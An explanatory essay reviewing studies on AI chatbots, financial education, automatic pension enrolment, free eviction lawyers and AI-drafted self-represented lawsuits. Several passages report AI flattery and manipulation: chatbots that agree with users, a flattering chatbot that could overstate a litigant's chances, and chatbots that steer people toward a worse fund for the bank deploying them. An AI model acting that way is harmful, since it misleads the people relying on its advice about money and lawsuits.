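Asking a chatbot to pick shares is riskier. In *AI managed household portfolios*, researchers had ChatGPT run actively managed portfolios from September 2025. It strongly favoured large companies, growth companies and shares that had recently risen. A chatbot may therefore suggest index funds to a user planning for retirement but recent risers to one trying to beat the market.

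People also follow only part of the advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension among eleven products, with a bonus based on how well their choices performed. They then showed each person one of two AI recommendations, one aggressive and one conservative, and let them revise their choices. Although 81% did so, they moved only about halfway towards the advice. Overall, 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to people's final choices. Adding a short explanation had no detectable effect.

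People who saw the aggressive advice ended up with higher expected returns and more risk, but no detectable difference in return per unit of risk. This is limited evidence against AI advice because Choi and colleagues compared two sets of recommendations with each other and had no group that went without advice. The recommendations also came from models OpenAI had released by spring 2024, which are far behind today's. A more lasting concern is that two models given identical information recommended quite different levels of risk, and the savers could not know which kind of advice they had received.

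Chatbots may do more to get people to start investing. In *The Double-Edged Mind*, Damm, Bauer and colleagues gave 374 people access to a chatbot, a search engine or neither while they made investment decisions. Those with the chatbot were more likely to enter the share market and stay in it. That could matter more for small savers than better portfolios do, because money in a current account earns almost nothing. But *The Double-Edged Mind* also reports that people used the chatbot to confirm beliefs the researchers had planted, since users could steer even an unbiased chatbot towards the answer they wanted.

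Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024) surveyed 2,175 retail investors (individuals who invest their own money) for *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* and found that nearly half were using generative AI, mainly to gather and interpret information. The survey left out households with no investments, so it provides little evidence on whether chatbots reach them.

Knowledgeable users may also get more out of AI. Alex Kim and colleagues ran an experiment, summarised in LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors*, in which they gave people AI summaries of companies' earnings calls. Compared with reading the raw transcripts, summaries matched to the reader's level improved earnings forecasts by 18% for sophisticated participants and 7% for unsophisticated ones, widening the gap between them. In *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial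 Intelligence*, Ecker, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed questions about shares put to one of China's largest AI platforms, more than 1.7 million of them by HEC Paris's count. In the paper's 2025 version, differences between users explained most of the variation in the answers.

The comparison between small investors and institutions is more hopeful. Investment firms had been using expensive AI tools to digest company calls for years before ChatGPT made something similar free. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that the information gap between sophisticated institutions and some retail investors appears to be shrinking. But a smaller gap between a hedge fund and a keen amateur trader doesn't help people who own no shares.

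Evidence on what investors do with their own money is thinner and more mixed. Ecker and colleagues found that use of the Chinese platform was associated with more informed trading but also with lower liquidity, which makes shares harder to trade without moving their price. David Hirshleifer and co-authors found that AI-written investing posts on one platform were associated with better-informed trading by small investors. On WallStreetBets, an online forum known for speculative bets, AI use tended to rise after surges of buying, and higher volatility and more lottery-like returns followed.

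Some investors now let AI make the decisions as well. By early September, customers of Autopilot, a service that copies other portfolios' trades, had about $49.4 million in a portfolio run by Anthropic's model Claude, according to Finance Magnates' *Retail Investors Put $27 Million Into Claude Trading Portfolio After 19% Gain*. Autopilot reported that the portfolio had gained 31.1% since its launch in March. Six months is far too short to tell skill from luck, and a 31.1% gain on $500 is about $155.

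## Financial education and automatic saving

Wealthfront's software chose the investments, so its clients needed to know very little. Financial education is meant to help people make better decisions themselves. In principle it could do more than a robo-adviser, because knowledge helps with borrowing and budgeting as well as investing. The strongest case for it is an economic model in which differences in financial knowledge account for a large share of inequality in retirement wealth.

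### A model in which knowledge builds wealth

*Optimal Financial Knowledge and Wealth Inequality* (Lusardi, Michaud and Mitchell, 2017) models people who decide throughout their lives how much to spend and save, and how much effort to put into learning about finance. Knowledge lets them earn more on their savings, but it fades unless they keep it up. Their incomes and investment returns are uncertain, and government benefits keep them out of complete poverty. People with different amounts of schooling have the same preferences but different earnings.

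In the model, high earners learn more about finance, partly because they have more to invest and so gain more from a better return. They also need to save more, because Social Security, the American state pension, replaces a smaller share of their wages. A cleaner whose pension will replace most of her wages needs few savings, so she gains little by learning to invest them, whereas an engineer whose pension will replace a much smaller share of her salary has to save a lot and gains far more. The engineer ends up with larger savings and a higher return on them, so financial knowledge adds to the inequality caused by pay.

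Lusardi and colleagues found that this model produced much more wealth inequality than models in which people could save in only one asset or in which returns depended only on their mix of assets. They estimated that financial knowledge accounts for 30–40% of inequality in retirement wealth.

The estimate assumes that knowledgeable people earn higher returns even from a similar mix of assets. The Norwegian records offer some support, since graduates earned higher returns than others with similar wealth and portfolios, but only by about 0.6 percentage points a year. In Sweden, households at every level of wealth did about as well as a passive portfolio with the same risks. If knowledge raises returns by less than the model assumes, it explains less of the inequality.

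The estimate also does not mean that free knowledge would cut inequality by 30–40%. The cleaner in the model stays uninformed because learning isn't worthwhile for her. A free course lowers the cost of learning, but she still has little to invest, and the engineer can take the course too.

### What courses change

People who take financial courses may already be more careful with money, so comparing them with everyone else is misleading. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning some people to a course and others to none by chance, so any later difference between the groups is probably due to the course.

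Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer (2014), in *Financial Literacy, Financial Education, and Downstream Financial Behaviors*, pooled 201 studies, only some of them randomised. They found that financial education explained 0.1% of the variation in financial behaviour, and less among people on low incomes. Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues (2022), in *Financial education affects financial knowledge and downstream behaviors*, pooled 76 randomised trials with more than 160,000 participants and concluded that education worked. Their estimate of its effect on behaviour was at least three times as large as the one Fernandes and colleagues obtained from randomised trials.

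Fernandes and colleagues reported how much of the variation in an outcome financial education explained. Kaiser and colleagues converted those figures into standard deviation effects to compare the two sets of results. These effects measure a change against how much the outcome typically varies between people. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of a group to about the 54th percentile.

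| Estimate, in standard deviations | Knowledge | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues (12 papers on knowledge, 13 trials on behaviour) | 0.13 | 0.018 |
| Kaiser and colleagues, more trials but the same averaging method | – | 0.065 |
| Kaiser and colleagues, allowing courses to differ in effect | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| The same, corrected for unpublished results | 0.15 | 0.057 |

Most of the increase came from newer trials. Fernandes and colleagues had 13 trials that measured behaviour, and Kaiser and colleagues had 64. Adding the newer trials raised the estimate from 0.018 to 0.065. Kaiser and colleagues also could not reproduce the original result and found four errors in how the earlier team had coded its trials.

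The rest came from a different way of averaging. Fernandes and colleagues assumed that every course had the same true effect, which lets the largest and most precise trials dominate. A trial with a standard error of 0.02 gets 25 times the weight of one with a standard error of 0.10. But the courses ranged from a brochure to intensive classroom teaching, and a precise trial of a brochure is weak evidence about a long course. If true effects typically vary by about 0.1 between courses, the more precise trial should get only about twice the weight. Kaiser and colleagues estimated that at least 86% of the variation between trials reflected real differences between courses, so their method, which allows for those differences, seems better.

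The 0.1% figure also makes the effect sound smaller than it is. If half the people get the course, an effect of 0.063 standard deviations explains about 0.1% of the variation in an outcome. Kaiser and colleagues pointed out that the typical education programme in developing countries explains less than half a percent of the variation in test scores, yet is worth more than half a year of ordinary schooling.

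However, their own estimate shrinks once it is corrected for unpublished failures. World Bank economist David McKenzie reports in *Do financial literacy interventions actually work better than I think they do?* that the correction in the published version lowers the effect on behaviour to 0.057 standard deviations. That is close to the 0.063 implied by the figure that made financial education look useless in 2014. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether an effect of that size is worth having.

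McKenzie converted the effect into money using a trial in the Philippines. Average savings there were about $142, with a standard deviation of $164, so an effect of 0.057 standard deviations adds about $9. Even the uncorrected effect of 0.10 would add only about $16. Among the trials that reported costs, the median course cost $23 per person and the average was $60. An AI tutor that costs almost nothing could make a $9 gain worthwhile, but the lower cost would not increase the gain.

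Low-income participants gained slightly less than others in Kaiser and colleagues' trials, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 72% of the estimates came from programmes aimed at people on low incomes, so this is better evidence than Fernandes and colleagues had. But effects that are equal in standard deviations can be very unequal in dollars. In a group whose savings have a standard deviation of $20,000, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is worth $2,000, more than a hundred times its value for the Philippine savers.

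The evidence on wealth itself is much weaker. Kaiser and colleagues sorted the 458 effects on behaviour into borrowing, saving, budgeting, insurance and money sent home by migrants, none of which is total wealth. Saving comes closest, with 54 trials, but a person can raise the balance in one account by emptying another or by borrowing more. Researchers could check participants' reports against bank or government records in only a few trials. Half of the estimates measured behaviour less than six months after the course, and only seven trials followed it for two years or more. The average effect in those seven was 0.057 standard deviations before any correction for unpublished results.

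Longer-run evidence comes from American states that began requiring personal finance for high school graduation. Researchers compared students who graduated just before and just after the rule changed, in states with and without such rules. According to the studies that Kaiser and colleagues reviewed, the requirements raised credit scores and reduced defaults and the use of payday loans, which are small loans at very high interest. One would expect these gains if knowledge helps people with few assets mainly by preventing expensive mistakes. But the later of two studies found no detectable effect on investment or credit from requirements introduced between 1957 and 1982, which often amounted to a single talk by someone from a bank.

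Voluntary courses also struggle to attract people. McKenzie and colleagues sent 40,000 letters in Mexico City inviting people to a course, and 42 responded. Even after offering people $72 to attend, they struggled to fill places. In another Mexican trial, with 100,000 credit card customers, only 0.8% of those offered training took it. The one programme McKenzie thought really succeeded taught Indonesian migrants and their families together, just before the migrants left for much better-paid jobs abroad. McKenzie concluded that teaching works best immediately before a large decision that people don't understand.

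### Saving by default

Employers can raise workers' saving without teaching them about finance. Under automatic enrolment, a new employee starts paying into a pension unless she opts out, and the plan invests the money for her. Some employers add automatic escalation, which raises her contribution each year, typically by 1% of pay. Both policies rely on people leaving things as they are, so they reach workers who would ignore an offer of a financial course.

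Early studies found that automatic enrolment greatly increased the number of people saving, and many governments adopted it. Its long-run effects turned out to be smaller. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, escalation or both between 2005 and 2011. They compared about 62,000 people hired in the year after the change with about 56,000 hired in the year before it. Extending the early studies' method to these firms gave an estimated increase in saving of 2.6% of income, but allowing for what happened later reduced the estimate to 0.6%.

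On a constant salary of $40,000, 0.6% is $240 a year. Over 40 years, at the 5% return the study assumes, that grows to about $29,000. An increase of 2.6% would have produced about $126,000.

Choi, Laibson and colleagues give four reasons for the smaller effect:

- Workers who had to sign up for themselves often did so later, and raised their contributions faster than workers enrolled automatically.
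- Many people refused the yearly increases. In a wider group of 21 firms, 43% of employees accepted the first increase and 29% accepted the third.
- Employers often top up a worker's savings, but she may lose some or all of that money if she leaves within a few years. At the nine firms, between 43% and 90% of employees left within five years.
- People who left took 42% of the money in their accounts as cash, even though withdrawing early usually means paying tax and a 10% penalty.

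The last problem particularly affects low-paid workers with small accounts. At the time, an employer could close an account holding less than $1,000 and send the worker a cheque without asking her. Automatic enrolment created many such accounts, so workers hired under it cashed out a larger share of their savings on average than earlier hires did.

The 0.6% estimate also assumes that each new employer runs the same kind of plan. In research that Choi, Laibson and colleagues cite, workers whose old employer had enrolled them automatically were less likely to save at a new job where they had to sign up themselves. In other research, extra borrowing, excluding mortgages and car loans, offset about 20% of the pension saving that automatic enrolment creates, though people enrolled automatically were less likely to get into financial distress.

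Automatic enrolment seems to help the people who save least. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) used data from more than 100 American pension plans and a representative British sample. After three years, average savings had risen modestly, but inequality in savings had fallen significantly. An earlier summary by Choukhmane reported that, over a lifetime, the effect on wealth was negligible except among the lowest earners, because most other workers would have started saving eventually.

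This is more encouraging for reducing inequality than the average suggests, although it covers only people whose jobs offer a pension, and the amounts are small next to the assets of rich households. Pensions could also be made harder to cash in, or contribution rates could follow workers between jobs, as Choi, Laibson and colleagues propose. Only the few people who design the plan need the expertise to choose these rules.

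### AI tutors and coaches

A chatbot avoids two of the problems McKenzie encountered, because people don't have to attend a class and can ask for help while they are choosing a mortgage or a pension. In a 2025 survey, more than half of Americans said they had asked AI for financial advice, while about 40% had worked with a human adviser (Blumberg, 2026).

*Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) reports three preregistered studies in which chatbots designed to correct financial misconceptions did so durably. People found answers pitched below their level less credible and changed their minds less, so a good tutor has to judge how much its pupil already knows.

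A Belgian trial shows how much a tutor's design can matter. *The Double-Edged Sword of AI* (Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte, 2025) reports the trial, which ran from January to May 2025 and assigned 2,440 secondary school pupils to ordinary lessons on income tax, a general chatbot, or a chatbot tailored to the Belgian tax code that adapted to each pupil's answers. The tailored chatbot raised the completion rate by 9.7 percentage points, while the general one lowered it by 5.0 points.

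Most pupils never finished, and Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte counted those who didn't as having learned nothing. On that basis, the tailored chatbot raised scores by 0.036 standard deviations, and the general one had no effect. Two months later, neither had a detectable benefit for the pupils offered it. The general chatbot discouraged pupils in technical and vocational schools more than others. Pupils who finished with it had started with clearly higher scores than those who gave up. Chatbots have improved a lot since early 2025, but a better one still has to keep the attention of pupils who find the subject hard.

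Other experiments suggest that AI helps knowledgeable people more. In *Learning From AI-Generated Financial Educational Content* (2026), people who read lessons written by ChatGPT reported knowing more about budgeting, debt and investing, and those who started with higher financial literacy reported larger gains. These self-reports may not match what people actually learned.

Less knowledgeable people also ask for advice differently. Choukhmane and colleagues simulated the results of following GPT-5.2's advice, comparing prompts written by people who did well and badly on a financial literacy test. The simulated people had the same incomes and investment returns. Following the advice from the less literate group's prompts left people with nearly $50,000, or 4.11%, less at age 60, according to MIT Sloan. That is a fairly small loss from a poor prompt. But the simulation assumes that people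 follow the advice, and the South Korean savers who saw AI recommendations moved only about halfway towards them.

People who follow AI advice depend on whoever controls the AI. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was strictly better. The share choosing the better fund rose by more than 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it, and fell by almost 30 when a chatbot promoted the worse one. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers who were paid to persuade had significantly less influence. A bank could therefore use a free AI adviser to sell poor products, and customers who can compare funds themselves are better protected.

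The clearest benchmark for an AI financial coach is a trial of human coaching. *Evaluating the effectiveness of financial coaching* (2025) tested a year-long programme of education, advice and encouragement with Catholic Charities Dallas, using credit records to track the results. Clients were more likely to use a budget, TIAA reported, but coaching had no significant effect on their credit scores or on how much of their debt was with collection agencies. The effects on that debt tended to be larger for clients who were young, less educated or in worse financial shape at the start.

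An AI coach could be available for longer and at any hour, but its clients, too, may understand their debts and be unable to pay them. A randomised trial registered as *The Impact of AI Integration in Personal Finance Education* should give better evidence. Researchers from Stanford and other universities are adding AI tools to some of about 70 college personal finance classes, and will test students' knowledge and check their credit records. The trial runs until May 2027.

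## Legal help in eviction courts and AI-drafted lawsuits

People who fall behind on rent or debts can end up in court, often against an opponent with a lawyer. In Shelby County, Tennessee, which includes Memphis, 91% of landlords and 5% of tenants have a lawyer in eviction cases. If tenants lose their homes because they lack legal expertise, free lawyers should help them a lot, and AI that does part of a lawyer's job might help too. A randomised trial in Memphis tested the effect of giving tenants free lawyers.

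### Free lawyers in Memphis

For *Legal Assistance for Evictions*, Caspi and Rafkin (2024) worked with The Works, a local non-profit that could represent only some of the tenants who applied. A lottery picked 307 tenants to be offered a free lawyer, while another 833 got only an email with general information about their rights. More than 90% of the tenants were Black and nearly 80% were women. They typically had incomes of about $1,300 a month, paid more than $900 in rent and owed their landlords about $2,000.

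Tennessee law limited what the lawyers could do. A landlord can sue over any amount of unpaid rent, and a tenant has few defences unless the landlord failed to give proper notice. For example, a tenant can't use a leaking roof as a defence unless she complained about it before she stopped paying.

Even so, the lawyers made a large difference. Among tenants without the offer, 61% had an eviction judgment within 180 days of the landlord's court filing. A judgment allows the landlord to have the sheriff remove the tenant. The offer of a lawyer lowered that share by 13.9 percentage points. Some tenants never replied to the offer or had a hearing too soon, so the offer raised the share with one of the programme's lawyers by only 61 points. Accounting for this and for tenants' characteristics, Caspi and Rafkin estimate an effect of 22.5 points for tenants who took a lawyer because of the offer.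 Lawyers also cut the average sum that courts ordered tenants to pay by $1,196, from $2,311.

Only two of the 16 lawyers specialized in eviction, working full time for The Works. The other 14 had day jobs in fields such as estate law and personal injury and received brief training. The specialists avoided judgments slightly more often, but the difference could have been due to chance. Most tenants seem to have needed someone who would turn up and take a few standard steps, such as asking the court for a continuance, a postponement that gives the tenant more time.

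### When the rent fund closed

For the first half of the trial, tenants could also apply to a $100 million pandemic emergency fund, which paid overdue rent and usually a month of future rent. Payments in the trial averaged about $4,000, Rafkin said in *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases* (2026), a Proof Over Precedent podcast interview. A lawyer could postpone the hearing, speed up the application and persuade the landlord to drop the case in return for the money. The fund closed at the end of 2022.

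| | Fund open | Fund closed |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment within 180 days, tenants without the offer | 57% | about 73% |
| Reduction from having a lawyer | 37 points | 8 points |

The 8-point estimate has a standard error of 6.9, so the true effect could be zero or as large as 21 points. But the drop between the two periods is unlikely to be due to chance. After the fund closed, lawyers still lowered the rate of judgments within 30 days by 18.6 points, but most of the tenants who avoided an early judgment had one against them later.

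The lottery decided who got a lawyer, but the timing of the fund's closure in January 2023 was not random, so something else might have changed at the same time. Caspi and Rafkin looked for evidence that the money explained the difference between the two periods. Before the fund closed, they had announced that they would compare these periods, so they did not choose the comparison after seeing the results. While the fund was open, having a lawyer raised a tenant's chance of getting money from it by 23.8 percentage points. Lawyers asked for continuances just as often after it closed.

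Caspi and Rafkin also looked only at tenants who applied while the fund was open, and adjusted for whether each one received money. This reduced the effect of a lawyer's offer on judgments from 21 points to about 9, close to the 4 points they found after the closure. The adjustment works only if tenants who got money were otherwise like those who didn't. To relax that assumption, they used chance differences in when tenants applied, since those who applied in a busy week were less likely to be paid, and found a similar result. In the 2026 interview, Rafkin estimated that the money explained about half of the change, and said this evidence was weaker than the evidence from the lottery.

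Rafkin and Soltas (2024) found that money without a lawyer also had small effects on evictions for Memphis tenants generally, partly because of who applied to the fund. Tenants needed their landlord's help with the paperwork, so those on good terms with their landlord were more likely to complete it, and they were probably in less danger of eviction to begin with. Some tenants who lost the Memphis lottery instead got a counsellor who coached them but did not go to court or talk to the landlord. Caspi said this was not enough, though the group had only about 200 people and many heard from a counsellor long after their case had ended.

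Legal help and money were therefore complements, like investment advice and savings in the earlier example of two households. The lawyer cost $250 to $325 a case, much less than the $4,000 payment, so if AI had done the lawyer's work for free, the package would have cost only about 7% less.

Results from other cities fit this picture fairly well. *Investigating the Impact of Kansas City's Tenant Right to Counsel Program* (2026) reports that eviction judgments fell in Kansas City, relative to neighbouring towns, after the city began providing free lawyers in June 2022. Many American cities still had pandemic rent funds then, so the result may not conflict with the one from Memphis. In a well-known earlier trial in New York, lawyers could also help tenants get emergency rent money. Caspi and Rafkin estimate that the availability of such money explains a little over half of the differences between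 trials of eviction lawyers. Jim Greiner, the Harvard law professor who interviewed them, suggested that stronger legal defences might work as well as money, since lawyers would then have something to argue. New York, California and Massachusetts give tenants more defences than Tennessee.

### Why tenants still wanted a lawyer

After the fund closed, Caspi and Rafkin asked 227 applicants to choose between a lawyer and various sums of cash, and carried out some of the choices so that people had a reason to answer honestly. On average, tenants valued a lawyer at $691, about half a month's income, and 42% preferred one to $1,000. Lawyers' effect on judgments implied a value of only $75, but that estimate counted only the wages people lose after an eviction, the one benefit Caspi and Rafkin could credibly put a dollar value on.

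Whether free lawyers look like a good use of public money depends on how much a lawyer is worth to tenants. A lawyer cost the programme about $260 after subtracting savings on other public services. At a value of $75, tenants get about 30 cents for each dollar spent, so giving them cash would be better. At $691, they get about $2.70. Neither estimate counts what landlords lose.

Tenants may have misunderstood the choice, since they could have taken the $600, hired a lawyer in Memphis for around $300 and kept the rest. But people valued an iPad at only $108 on average under the same method, so they weren't simply ignoring the cash. Even tenants who knew that a lawyer probably wouldn't prevent a judgment valued one at more than $600, according to Caspi.

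The reasons tenants gave suggest benefits that court records don't show. Most said a lawyer would reduce their stress (63%) or help them negotiate out of court (56%), and only 39% expected one to fight the eviction in court. One man who used a wheelchair knew he would have to leave because the new owners had raised the rent. His lawyer won a delay, which gave him time to find an accessible flat, and he said he would have chosen the lawyer over $1,000. A chatbot could explain the process to a worried tenant at any hour and perhaps draft a request for more time, but the lawyers in Memphis also spoke to the judge and the landlord for tenants.

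### A self-help website in Arizona

A trial in Arizona comes closer to testing what free legal software can do on its own. Daniel Bernal helped design a website for tenants facing eviction, which he described in Stanford Law School's *Eviction and the Promise of Self-Help Technologies*. Some tenants received letters with a link to the site, where they could look up their case, check which defences applied to them, sign up for text reminders and generate court documents. The designers hoped to reach tenants who lose by default because they never respond to the lawsuit.

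The self-help assistance did not change court attendance or overall case results, and it harmed some of the tenants who received it. Hispanic tenants who received it were more likely to face a writ of restitution, the order that removes a tenant, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025). The same source reports that tenants of corporate landlords were less likely to have their landlord drop the case. In *Eviction by Design*, which appears to describe the same trial, Bernal (2019) found that tenants who received the help were significantly more likely to owe their landlords more money.

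The researchers suggested that some tenants had been doing better before they learned how to resist. Without the website, corporate landlords dropped cases about 5 percentage points more often than other landlords and settled out of court about 6 points more often, which suggests they were suing mainly to collect rent. Suppose a tenant owes $900 and would have offered to pay it in three instalments, which her landlord would have accepted. The website instead helps her file a defence that is too weak to win, the landlord asks the court to evict her, and she loses her home.

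This explanation is only a guess, because the trial didn't record how landlords reacted. The evidence that there was no overall benefit is stronger than the evidence of harm to particular groups, because researchers who look at enough subgroups will find some that did worse by chance. According to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel, the researchers noted that their results matched earlier studies of self-help letters and texts sent to people in civil cases.

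A modern chatbot can do much more than the Arizona website, which mostly presented options and filled in forms. It could ask how much rent a tenant owes and whether she can raise the money, then advise her to negotiate. But to give the right advice in a case like the one above, it would have to judge how the landlord was likely to respond. Lawyers who appear in the same court every week learn this from experience, and a tenant who has never faced eviction may not think to ask about it.

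### Trials under way in Los Angeles

Los Angeles should provide a larger test. In 2023, nearly 92% of landlords in eviction cases there had lawyers, compared with about 14% of tenants, and about a third of cases ended in default, according to Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court*. More than half of tenants never filed an answer, the document used to contest the case.

*Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court* (Bernal and Caspi, 2026) describes a registered trial of 20,000 cases, divided into ten groups by the last digit of the court's case number. Depending on the group, tenants get the old notice or a redesigned one, with or without links to the case documents and an online filing tool. Some also get text reminders. The trial is big enough to detect a rise of about 3 percentage points in the share of tenants filing an answer with the new notice, and about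 2 points with the reminders. It will also measure judgments and dismissals, so it could show whether more answers lead to fewer evictions. If the link makes no difference to evictions, the reasons may be the same as in Arizona.

The Stanford team and the court plan to test AI tools next. One will direct people to legal help that suits their case, and another will help court staff find legal errors in a landlord's paperwork before the court enters a default judgment. The second tool could help tenants who never open a letter or use a chatbot, much as automatic pension enrolment helps workers who would never sign up. It helps only when the landlord's paperwork contains an error, so it can do little for a tenant who simply owes the rent.

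### AI-drafted lawsuits in federal courts

People already use AI in federal courts on a large scale. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since 2005, excluding prisoners' cases and mass lawsuits. For most of that time, about 11% of cases involved a self-represented litigant, someone without a lawyer, but the share reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of about 23,000 a year between 2005 and 2022 to 41,490 in 2025, according to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*.

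The growth came mainly in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where the main task is to explain clearly what happened. There was almost no growth in patent and securities fraud cases, which need long technical work.

Judges and court staff had more work as a result. Every motion, response and order adds an entry to the court's record of a case. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Since the number of these cases had risen by about 80%, entries per case seem to have risen by very roughly 40%. Cases did not finish any faster. Courts can't hire more judges without an act of Congress.

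Shah and Levy couldn't see who had used a chatbot, so they looked for signs of AI writing in complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. They randomly chose 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran them through detection software made by Pangram Labs. The software flagged one of the 800 complaints filed before 2023, 10.5% of those from 2025 and 18% of those from early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the last figure could easily be off by 5 points either way.

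*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) scored 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs, from civil rights and "other statutory" cases, on three features of style that other researchers had linked to AI writing. Because a few people naturally write like a chatbot, Cohen-Sasson set the cut-off using complaints written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. After subtracting the share expected to resemble AI writing by chance, the paper found AI drafting in 13.9% of later complaints that didn't use a standard court form.

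### Did AI cause the rise?

Everyone got ChatGPT at once, so Shah and Levy had no group without it for comparison. They could only compare the courts with their own past, and they say they have not identified a causal effect. Cohen-Sasson describes that study's design in similar terms. Even so, the timing is striking. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by about 3 points a year afterwards.

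Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations for the growth in self-represented cases. Household debt was climbing throughout the period, and people who fall behind on debts end up in court without the money for a lawyer. In 2025 federal agencies also dropped many consumer and civil rights cases, leaving people to sue for themselves. The growth began in 2021, before ChatGPT, and self-represented cases had also surged after the 2008 financial crisis.

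Hardship probably accounts for some of the rise, but it is hard to attribute most of it to these causes. The retreat of federal agencies can't explain why self-represented filings were already about 37% above their old average in 2024. Estimates of the earlier surge also differ. Georgetown Law puts it at 42% between 2008 and 2012, while court administrative data cited by Law360 Pulse show a rise of nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013.

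The critique also questions AI detectors, which can wrongly flag people writing in a second language and can miss reworded text. It notes that the accuracy test Shah and Levy relied on did not use legal documents. But the software wrongly flagged only one of their 800 older complaints, which suggests that it rarely flags human writing in court filings. Missed cases are the more serious problem, and they would make the published shares too low.

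In *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) added a comparison group in November, prisoners, who file many cases in the same courts but generally can't use chatbots. Across 89 federal districts, the share of self-represented cases rose 6.6 percentage points more among everyone else than among prisoners, or 5.7 points after allowing for an earlier trend. This rules out causes that affected all litigants alike, such as a change in how courts recorded cases. It doesn't rule out Georgetown Law's explanations, such as people falling behind on credit cards, because those would also have affected other litigants more than prisoners.

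Detectable AI drafting seems too rare to explain the whole rise in self-represented lawsuits. If the share of plaintiffs without lawyers had stayed at its old level, there would have been at least a fifth fewer self-represented civil rights cases after ChatGPT, and at least two fifths fewer in the "other statutory" category. Yet AI drafting was detectable in only 13.9% of the freely written complaints in the two categories. Either many people used AI in ways that left no trace, perhaps to decide whether to sue or to understand the procedure, or something besides AI contributed to the increase. The existing data can't separate these explanations.

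### More lawsuits, but few wins

Self-represented litigants rarely win in court. According to Law360 Pulse, judges dismissed about 60% of their cases before AI and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, and outright wins stayed below 1%.

Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI drafting did worse than other complaints from the same period, though they cited far more legal authorities and so looked more professional. Judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest, and 47.8% ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39%. By Cohen-Sasson's measure, which is evidently broader than Shah and Levy's, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the AI-flagged cases and 8.4% of the others.

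Cohen-Sasson suspects that AI has removed two filters on lawsuits. Writing a complaint used to be hard enough to put many people off, and a lawyer might have told them that their case was weak. A chatbot makes the writing easy and tends to agree with its user. But the comparison does not show that using AI harms a given person's case. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's text unread will leave obvious traces, while someone who uses it to check her own draft may leave none, so careless users are probably overrepresented among those whose AI use can be detected.

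People can also be better off even if their success rate falls. Zhang and colleagues model a person who hires a lawyer, sues alone or drops the matter, depending on which has the highest expected payoff. Suppose a lawyer costs $5,000 and wins 60% of the time, while a person suing alone wins 20% of the time and spends effort worth $1,000 doing the paperwork. Suing alone is the best choice for claims worth between $5,000 and $10,000, because smaller claims aren't worth the effort and larger ones justify a lawyer. If AI cuts the cost of the paperwork to $200, the range widens to between $1,000 and $12,000.

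People with claims of $1,000 to $5,000 are new to the courts. Someone with a $3,000 claim now has an expected gain of $400 (20% of $3,000, minus $200), where before she would have got nothing. People with claims of $10,000 to $12,000 used to hire lawyers. They will win less often, but they save enough on fees to come out ahead. The example assumes that people know their chances. If the person with the $3,000 claim has only a 5% chance and a flattering chatbot tells her it is 20%, she loses $50 on average by suing. The example also leaves out the filing fee, which is $405 in federal court, and the time of the judge and the other side.

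Filing counts suggest that the growth in lawsuits filed without lawyers includes both people who would otherwise have hired one and people new to the courts, who probably account for more of the increase. Cohen-Sasson found that after ChatGPT's release, plaintiffs without lawyers filed about 2,270 more cases a quarter, while plaintiffs with lawyers filed about 1,020 fewer. Even if all of those 1,020 cases were instead filed without a lawyer, they would explain less than half of the increase. More people may also be getting something, since a similar share of cases settles and far more are filed. If 23% of the cases filed in 2025 settle, that would be about 9,500 settlements, roughly double the old yearly figure. However, some settlements are worth very little, and the studies don't report the amounts.

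Individual cases suggest that drafting lawsuits with AI can help or hurt people who don't have a lawyer. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations over a discrimination case against universities that had rejected his son. None would take the case, so he and his son drafted the complaints with AI, and they have since partly defeated an attempt to dismiss one of the suits. James Tyminski, a lawyer who represents defendants, described a woman who filed five or six very long complaints, apparently with AI's help, until the judge threw out the whole case. He thought she would have recovered some money with a lawyer.

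Most complaints in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved since. But Zhang and colleagues report that in an October 2026 evaluation by Vals AI, a testing firm, the leading model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks in a benchmark of long legal assignments. A lawsuit is such an assignment, with replies and deadlines that continue for months after the complaint.

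### What the other side can buy

Landlords and creditors can use AI too. Mark Zuckerberg argues that everyone should have a superintelligent lawyer, but he does not address how much more legal AI a landlord or bank could afford than a tenant or borrower. Georgetown Law cites evidence that companies already use AI to file debt collection cases in bulk in state courts, many of which they win because the borrower never responds.

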